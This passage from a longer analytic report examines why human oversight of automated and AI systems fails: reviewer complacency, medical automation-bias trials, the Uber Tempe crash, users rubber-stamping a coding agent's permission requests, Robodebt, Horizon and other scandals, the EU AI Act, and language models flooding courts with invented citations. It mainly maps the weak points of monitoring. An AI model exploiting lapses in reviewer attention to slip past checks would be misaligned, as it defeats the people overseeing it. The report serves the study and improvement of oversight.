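The table uses invented figures to compare two systems. Each makes 10,000 decisions, and a person reviews every one. The first system errs often enough to keep its reviewer alert. The second makes a quarter as many errors, but its reviewer has come to trust it.

| | Less accurate system | More accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% |
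| Errors made | 200 | 50 |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 90% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 180 | 15 |
| Errors that pass | 20 | 35 |
| Decisions reviewed for each error caught | 56 | 667 |

The better system lets 15 more errors through. The last row helps to explain why its reviewer pays less attention. At two minutes per decision, the worse system's reviewer catches an error about every two hours. The better system's reviewer catches one every 22 hours, or nearly three working days, and every check in between seems a waste of time.

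The number of errors that pass is the number of decisions multiplied by the error rate and by the share of errors the reviewer misses. With the better system, the reviewer would have to catch 60% of the errors for only 20 to pass. Improving the system far enough removes the problem, because at an error rate below 0.2%, fewer than 20 errors would pass even if the reviewer caught none of them. Complacency therefore does most damage when a system is good enough that its reviewer stops checking carefully but still makes enough errors to need one.

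The calculation leaves out cases where a reviewer wrongly overturns a correct decision, which may become rarer as the reviewer comes to trust the machine. It also does not show how much attention falls in practice. The 1993 experiment found a large drop, but it tested students doing several tasks at once in a laboratory.

### Wrong advice in medicine

Doctors are better subjects than students at a flight simulator, because they have years of training and know that errors can kill. In the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists use a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

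| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, but the wrong suggestions may not have caused all of them. Diagnostic Imaging noted that the radiologists never read mammograms without suggestions. If they would have rated 60% correctly on their own, some of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures to hospitals, because the experiment measured reactions to supposed AI advice rather than to a working tool.

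In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a commercial tool, a narrow learned system that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with the tool. On the cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This change seems too small to explain the missed cancers, so the readers may have looked at some of them and dismissed them because the tool had not marked them.

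This study compares aided with unaided reading, but the unaided round always came first, so the readers may have become less willing to call women back the second time. In the second round, they correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women whom the tool had wrongly flagged, compared with 21% in the first, which fits this explanation. If the tool alone had been steering them, they should have done worse on these cases too.

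Randomised trials provide firmer evidence about cause. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations were all correct. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors chose to consult the model.

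The trial shows that faulty advice led to worse diagnoses than sound advice did. It had no group without AI, so it can't show that the doctors would have done better alone. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the frequency of errors doesn't show how often GPT-4o misleads doctors. In a 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, all 72 doctors received faulty advice on three of six cases. Those who also saw warning cues scored 7.6 points higher, which suggests that the doctors could have caught at least some of the errors.

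*From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with no advice. Showing the clinicians which parts of the image the model had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss.

A doctor who agrees with a wrong machine might have made the same mistake without it, since hard cases are hard for both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) checked for this by running the AI in every consultation but hiding its suggestions from some of the doctors. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its diagnosis gave the same one in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for doctors who could not see it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Counting every shared error as automation bias would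 therefore exaggerate the problem.

Expertise seems to protect doctors more than the early research suggested, though not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers judged 63.3% of the wrongly marked scans unremarkable when reading alone, but only 23.3% when they saw the AI's mark. Very experienced readers judged 63.3% unremarkable both times. Experts can inspect a false mark and reject it, but they have no particular spot to inspect when the AI fails to mark something, which may be why the experienced screeners in Taib and colleagues' study still missed so many cancers.

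### Losing the skill

Bainbridge worried that the first generation of supervisors relied on skills they had gained by doing the work by hand, which later generations would not have. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced a narrow learned system for highlighting such growths. In examinations done without the system, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

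A few months with the tool may have been enough to weaken these experienced doctors' ability to search without it. But the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired, and the patients may have differed. The result is a good reason to run a trial, but it does not establish that the doctors lost a skill, let alone permanently, since they may only have got used to waiting for the tool to highlight something.

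### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee sat at the wheel to intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the employee had been looking at her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

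The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber's engineers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. The engineers had built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard, and they relied on the operator to act during the delay. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking fitted by the car's manufacturer, Volvo, whenever Uber's own system was driving.

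Uber had also made the operator's task harder by cutting the number of employees in each test car from two to one. It had a camera pointed at the operator but seldom checked the recordings. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone, and that contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency.

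Looking at a phone while in charge of a car is a clear breach of duty, and many people in the operator's place would have kept watching the road. But Uber's design required someone to watch a car that usually drove itself, night after night, and to react within seconds on the one occasion when it mattered. Uber had ample reason, from research on vigilance, to expect that some operator would eventually fail. The software, a collection of narrow learned systems and fixed rules, did harm because it was poor at recognising a pedestrian but good enough the rest of the time.

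### Approving what a coding agent does

Programmers now supervise frontier agents in much the same way. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it changes a file or runs most commands. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these requests, and warned that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

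A high approval rate doesn't necessarily show complacency. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a user who approves only 93 wrongly refuses at least six. High approval is worrying if users accept harmful requests about as readily as harmless ones, but these figures don't separate the two kinds of request. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, which could be a better use of their attention.

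Studies of the resulting code are less reassuring, although the best-known ones used much weaker models. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, generally wrote less secure programs and were more likely to believe their programs were secure. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *Lost at C*, found a much smaller effect among 58 students. Those with an assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without.

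In both studies, people wrote short programs with suggestions from a machine. Someone reviewing a frontier agent's work may have to check thousands of lines of code written by a system that programs better and faster than they do. That reviewer is in a position close to that of Bainbridge's operator. As agents improve, reviewers are likely to find fewer errors, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot.

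### When trusting the machine is right

Experiments that test supervisors only on a machine's errors can make sensible people look foolish. Suppose that a machine is right 95% of the time, its supervisor is right 80% of the time, and the supervisor can't tell which cases the machine gets wrong. The supervisor then does best by following the machine every time. A researcher who tested this person only on the 5% of cases the machine gets wrong would see them accept every error, and might call it automation bias.

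Several of the same studies support the objection. Skitka's students responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events with the aid and 83.68 without it, even though the aid led them into new errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then revised their answers after seeing those of Llama 4 Scout, an open model that could look up medical sources. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

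Larger studies of breast screening also support using AI. In a Swedish trial described in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual arrangement, with the same rate of false alarms and 44.3% less reading work. Those figures measure performance across all the women screened. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many cancers that the tool missed, 14 out of 40, so their result shows what can happen to a woman whose cancer the tool overlooks. The shift in attention can also help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they found cancer more accurately.

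People can also trust a machine too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Doctors with the model would have done much better on these cases by copying its answers.

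But the benefit depends on how good the machine is at the task. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one 38 times and corrected a wrong one 29 times. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recalls that American hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of computer aids for reading mammograms before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the assumed benefit.

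Relying on a machine is a mistake when people could easily check a better source. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and glancing at one would have taken only a moment away from steering. The mistake was less obvious in Chanda and colleagues' study, where the model showed doctors its sources, which should have helped them detect its errors. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible. Still, a source that merely looks relevant can apparently stop people from thinking further.

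Continuing to trust a machine after evidence has shown it to be wrong is also a fault. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors an AI system that wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The doctors treated a series of patients and saw from the results that all were equally sensitive. They struggled to learn this when it contradicted the AI's classification.

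The value of checking a machine's decision is the chance that the machine is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer catches the error and by the loss this prevents. If the machine errs 0.5% of the time and the reviewer catches 90% of errors, checking a decision that could wrongly cost someone $10,000 is worth $45 on average. When the possible loss is only $100, the check is worth 45 cents, and skipping it is probably sensible. An inattentive reviewer who catches only 30% of errors reduces the value of the $10,000 check to $15, which may be less than the reviewer's time costs.

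However, the reviewer is usually not the person who bears the loss from a mistake. A caseworker who signs every recommendation without reading the file saves several minutes each time and will seldom hear about the mistakes. This may be rational for the caseworker, especially with a hundred more files waiting, but the arrangement is flawed if the agency, or the family whose benefits are at stake, believes that somebody has read the file.

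## Why has official human oversight failed to stop faulty systems?

Caseworkers, lawyers, auditors, appeal tribunals and ministers can all stop a faulty official system. In well-documented cases from Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Britain, none of them did so for years, and thousands of people lost money, jobs or their liberty over things they had not done. Inattention, such as caseworkers signing recommendations without reading them, cannot be the main reason. People stop checking machines that are usually right, but some of these systems were wrong so often that anyone who opened a few files would have noticed. Most of the software was very simple, so these cases are strong evidence of the harm weak systems can do.

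### Australia's Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated, rule-based system, which became known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later called the system "extremely rigid" because it would keep applying its rules until somebody changed them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

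Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. Robodebt took a person's income for a longer period, often a year, from tax records and averaged it across the fortnights. If this average was higher than what the person had reported for a fortnight, the software treated the difference as unreported income.

Suppose a casual worker packs fruit for the first half of the tax year, earning $2,000 a fortnight and claiming no benefits. When the season ends, she finds no other work and claims benefits for the second half. In this simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100.

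| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What the software assumed she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | None claimed | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $5,850, out of the $6,500 she received. She reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

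Much the same thing happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for half of the tax year and then claimed a student allowance. Her test case led the government to concede in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was invalid. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* describes an analysis of official data for the Royal Commission. Among claimants with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the tax year, and even on parenting payments only 5% to 10% did. The software's central assumption, that income was steady across the year, was therefore false for at least nine in ten of these people. This error did not always produce a false debt, because some people had in fact been overpaid.

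Before raising a debt, Australia's Robodebt system sent a letter telling the person to confirm or correct the tax figures. If the person didn't answer, or couldn't produce enough payslips and bank statements, the software kept the averaged figure and sent a demand. The government could then take the money from the person's benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. People often struggled to find the payslips and statements, which could be several years old, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved a first settlement with the victims. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) reports that the Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the system calculated and notified these debts.

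In total, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

### The warnings and the cost of ignoring them

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law. The Department of Human Services, which wanted to run the scheme, told ministers in February 2015 that the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging and said that no new law was necessary.

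*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved a second settlement, quotes the Royal Commission's findings on how this happened. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to his colleagues and later became prime minister, knew that the scheme still relied on averaging. It said he had learned only weeks earlier that averaging required new legislation, so he should have asked why the advice had changed. It concluded that he "chose not to inquire." Morrison has rejected the finding.

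The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined Morrison and five senior officials. It found that one official had intentionally misled the other department while they prepared the cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence.

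The Ombudsman's office opened its investigation in early 2017, after many press stories about false debts. The acting Ombudsman reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. He also found many problems. The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) lists inadequate testing, even worse staff training, and an agency that had known averaging was risky. But the scheme resumed and ran for another two and a half years.

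Meanwhile the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against official decisions, had rejected income averaging in about 29 rulings by the end of May 2017. Each ruling covered only one person's debt, and there was about one ruling for every 15,000 people the scheme eventually affected. The government kept using the method and did not appeal to a court, where a judge could have settled the question for everybody. Because the rulings were not published, people who appealed later could easily have been unaware of them. The Royal Commission later recommended publishing such rulings, according to a summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

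The government started refunding people in July 2020 and agreed to pay A$112 million in the first settlement. At that point Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he recalled the maxim that a "stuff up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then disclosed thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These led to the second settlement, worth up to A$548.5 million. Beach thought the case for deliberate or reckless misconduct was especially strong from 2017 onwards, though it never went to trial.

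The Royal Commission put the scheme's net cost to the government at A$565 million, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, and the second settlement could nearly double that. Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion. Payments on individually assessed claims are expected to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The settlement also compensates some people who were close to claimants who died partly because of the debts.

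### Three other failures

The Dutch tax authority used a narrow machine-learning system to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. Lacking Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. The applications with the highest scores went to an official for review, but the official could not see why the system had selected them.

A harsh rule multiplied the damage. If parents could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. A family that had received €12,000 and underpaid its share by €300 could therefore owe €12,000 instead of €300. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. The reclaims affected tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. It is unclear how much of this the scoring system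 caused, since many families came under suspicion because investigators distrusted their childminding agency. But the rule meant that a wrong flag could ruin a family, when under a milder rule it might have led only to an afternoon of paperwork.

According to Bridge Michigan (2024), the state of Michigan has acknowledged that no human double-checked the fraud accusations made by its unemployment agency's MiDAS system, and that the system automatically added large fines. MiDAS, which seems to have worked mainly by fixed rules, accused about 40,000 people between October 2013 and August 2015. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives an error rate as high as 93%.

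Because 93% of the accusations were false, even a careless check would have exposed the errors. An official who read ten files and recognised only 30% of the false accusations would have found nearly three on average. Victims sued in 2015, and a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024. The settlement covered only the roughly 8,100 people, of the 40,000, whose wages or other assets the state had seized since March 2015.

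Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, recorded sales and cash in post office branches. It did not make decisions about people, and it was not AI by any reasonable definition. When faults in the software made money appear to be missing, the Post Office blamed the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held most of that evidence, so sub-postmasters had to prove a fault in a system they could not inspect.

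The public inquiry found that several senior people at the Post Office knew about bugs in the original version of Horizon but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in the Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2025). More than 1,000 people faced prosecution and more than 10,000 are seeking redress, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*.

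Horizon shows that human oversight can fail even when the software has little ability. Courts sent people to prison based on records from faulty accounting software that could not argue, flatter or explain its figures. People might defer even more to a system that also gave fluent reasons for its output, though Horizon is not evidence of that.

### Why the checks did not work

In all four countries, the accused had to disprove the accusation, often with records they had lost or never held. This put the work on the people least able to do it and hid the errors. If an agency sends 1,000 demands, 800 of them wrong, and half of the people wrongly accused clear themselves, 200 real debts and 400 false ones remain. A manager who sees that 600 of the 1,000 demands held up may think the system works fairly well.

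Reviewers who did look at a case often lacked the information or authority to do much about it. The Dutch officials could not see why a case had been flagged. In Robodebt, the Australian tribunal could cancel a debt but could not stop the income averaging that produced it. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes the same problem in a current Australian programme, where a reviewer can only order another assessment, and the system then makes the decision again.

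The Australian government could have afforded to check Robodebt's debt notices, which makes lack of time a weaker excuse. At its peak, the scheme issued 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian Greens. If each check took two hours, the government would have needed 1,000 people working 40 hours a week. At A$50 an hour, each check would have cost A$100, while the average debt was about A$4,100. But the government had less reason to pay for checks because claimants bore the immediate cost of its errors.

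Responsibility for Robodebt was also split among Australian agencies. One department ran the scheme, another was responsible for the law it broke, and the tax office supplied the data. The lawyers who saw the problem did not control the scheme.

Many of those in charge had reasons not to find out more. If Robodebt's income averaging was unlawful, the government would lose a large part of the promised savings and have to refund what it had already taken. If Horizon was unreliable, the Post Office's past convictions and future prosecutions were both in doubt. The longer a faulty system runs, the more an institution stands to lose by admitting the fault, so early warnings are the easiest to act on. If the government had acted on the legal advice at Robodebt's start, it would have lost only a budget measure.

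### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on a person who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary published by EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers.

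Elish's examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, and the pilots of an Air France jet that crashed in 2009. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column, adds the operator of the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

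That operator had been looking at her phone, so a person in a moral crumple zone can still be partly at fault. Elish objects that such people are blamed out of proportion to the control they had. The sub-postmasters are a clearer case, because most had done nothing except use the software their contracts required.

A company or agency that adds a reviewer with no time or authority does little to make its system safer. It does gain somebody to blame when the system fails, which gives it less reason to repair the system.

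### Does requiring a human reviewer help?

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they can do more harm than good. He cites evidence that people are bad at overseeing algorithms, so a reviewer often fails to provide the protection that the policy promises. He also argues that having a human reviewer makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system it could not otherwise defend, and that both the agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility for the results. A rule meant as a safeguard may therefore put more faulty systems into use.

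Green would replace reliance on human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. It could then adopt the system only if the public reviewed and approved its case through a democratic process.

A natural objection is that removing human oversight is worse. MiDAS and Robodebt caused harm after agencies had removed people from the decisions, and IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* sums up the Royal Commission's main message as "There should have been a human in the loop".

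Human review would surely have helped in Michigan, where almost anybody who read the files would have noticed that most of the accusations were false. The argument for review is less convincing for the Netherlands, where officials did review the flagged applications, or for Horizon, where investigators, lawyers, judges and juries all examined individual cases. Review seems to help when errors are common and visible in the file and the reviewer is free to reject the result.

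The reply also misses part of Green's proposal, which is to require proof that reviewers can do the job before anybody relies on them. He does not want agencies to dismiss their reviewers and let the software decide. For Robodebt, the government would have had to compare averaged incomes with real payslips, and a few dozen cases would have exposed the error. Officials who misled their colleagues and the Ombudsman might have misled a public review too, but that would have been harder with benefit lawyers and welfare groups reading the results.

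### What European law will ask of overseers

The European Union has decided to require human oversight. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
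- interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it in a particular case;
- stop it safely.

The EU AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

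These duties would have helped the Dutch officials who could not tell why an application had been flagged. The duty to keep overseers aware of over-reliance is less promising, since warnings did little to help the students in Skitka's flight experiments. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an organisation could comply without producing the kind of evidence Green asks for.

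A larger gap is that the law's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. It probably would not have covered Robodebt or Horizon, although they did as much damage as many systems it covers could.

The duties are not yet in force either. The first were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as deciding on benefits, and the later one to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

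### Was it the government or the software?

A sceptic can fairly argue that software had little to do with these failures. Ministers wanted savings, officials concealed legal advice, Dutch law ruined families over small sums, and the Post Office prosecuted people while some of its senior staff knew about the bugs. Income averaging doesn't need software either, since a clerk can do it by hand. Beach called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration", and Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms since then do little about the structural causes of such disasters.

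Much of this is true, but it doesn't show what would have happened if officials had carried out the same policies by hand. Australia provides a partial comparison. The Department of Human Services had sometimes averaged incomes before Robodebt, but the Royal Commission noted that the department had never used the method the way Robodebt did. Automation made averaging the default for hundreds of thousands of people.

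The software's speed made the damage harder to contain, because it could issue 20,000 notices a week. An agency that had to hire and train 1,000 people instead would have expanded gradually, and complaints and tribunal rulings would have started to arrive while the scheme was still small.

Robodebt's automation made errors more uniform as well as more numerous. Clerks make different mistakes from one another, and some would have phoned an employer, found that a claimant had worked for only half the year and closed the file. The software made the same mistake in every case where nobody supplied better figures. Clerks can also refuse, complain to a union or talk to a journalist. Robodebt's frontline staff could still do some of this, but the scheme no longer required their agreement to raise a debt.

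Deniability is harder to measure, but it may matter most. When a clerk raises a false debt, a court can ask the clerk why they decided that the person owed the money. Under Robodebt there was often no such decision to examine, only a calculation and a letter that the claimant had failed to answer. It was still possible to hold people responsible, but it took a Royal Commission to find out who had known what, more than three years after the scheme ended.

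The software alone would have been harmless. If the agency had treated a mismatch as a reason to ring the employer, the same averaging program would mostly have led to wasted phone calls.

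## What happens to institutions when convincing text costs almost nothing?

Robodebt sent out demands faster than people could find the payslips to answer them. With language models, anyone can now do the reverse and send a court, a journal or a regulator more pages than its staff can read. In November 2023, an essay published by the research centre Imagining the Digital Future warned that government agencies and other institutions were "ripe for exploitation even by very basic AI agents". The essay offered no data, but data now exist for courts, science, software and government, and they only partly support the warning.

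### Effort as a sign of seriousness

An institution that accepts submissions from strangers can't investigate all of them, so it relies partly on the effort behind each one. A ten-page legal complaint, or a job application that discusses the employer's products, used to take hours to write, so few people wrote one they expected to fail. This kept the number of submissions close to what the staff could read. Effort was never a good measure of merit, though, since cranks work hard too and some people with a good case can't put it into writing.

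A language model removes most of the work of writing a submission, but reviewing it takes as much work as before. Suppose reviewers can read 100 submissions a week and choose which ones to read at random when they receive more.

| | Genuine submissions | Worthless submissions | Genuine ones read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap text | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| A flood of worthless text | 60 | 240 | 20 |
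| The same flood, after a screen that removes 90% of the worthless submissions and 10% of the genuine ones | 54 | 24 | 54 |
| A flood of good text | 300 | 0 | 100 |

In the second row, the reviewers read more than before but get through only a third of the genuine submissions. Queuing the rest doesn't help, because the queue grows by 200 a week. A submission that arrives after ten weeks would wait 20 weeks to be read.

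The worthless submissions only have to look genuine until someone has read them, and a general language model can easily make them do so. Even a crude screen recovers most of the loss. But screening doesn't help in the last row of the table, where the reviewers do more good than they used to and still leave 200 genuine submissions unread.

### Invented citations and new litigants

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about such fabrications. The list had about 712 entries in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher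 tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

A judge or an opposing lawyer can identify an invented case by looking it up, without special software. Charlotin's list leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, because it includes only decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI. In nearly all of them, the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. Sometimes this was the person deciding the dispute. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist.

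Courts have mostly responded case by case. The legal data company Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction, and where an entry gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions new court rules that require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but did not adopt it.

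Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered, and the number seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models. The decline may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Charlotin will probably find more cases from recent months. The quarterly figures imply that more than 900 entries on his list date from before 2026, but the list had only about 712 at the end of 2025, so he apparently found about 200 of the older decisions after the year ended.

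The larger change for courts is the number of cases. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, a paper from November 2026, covers 89 federal court districts in the US. From 2005 to 2022, the share of non-prisoner civil cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1%. In 2025 it was about 17%, or 41,377 cases. Self-represented cases were up 62% from 2019, while cases with lawyers on both sides were down 3%. The increase was greatest in suits that take a lot of drafting, where a language model would help most.

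*Pro Se Automation* reports that the number of documents and other entries that courts recorded in the first 180 days of self-represented cases rose by 158% from the years before AI to 2025, and that the cases were not ending any sooner. Its researchers also ran a text detector on 1,600 complaints from 2019 to 2026. It flagged almost none of the early complaints as machine-written, but more than 18% of those from 2026.

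Some of this text has value. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that research on AI-written filings blames people without lawyers for the strain on courts, relies on detectors that give only a limited signal, and hasn't shown that AI leads to weaker cases. *The New Pro Se* (2026) offers some evidence on the last point, associating AI with more dismissals (61.1% against 53.6%) and no better chance of winning. But it also finds that the complaints its detector flagged were substantially more likely to come from people filing for the first time, and a beginner can have a sound claim dismissed for a procedural mistake. Some of these people probably had a grievance all along, but the difficulty of writing a complaint had kept them out of court.

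### Machine-written papers and reviews

Scientific papers have no opposing lawyer to look up their references, and even a careful reviewer may never look at the bibliography. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 referred to works that don't exist. These invented references were spread thinly over many papers, and moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

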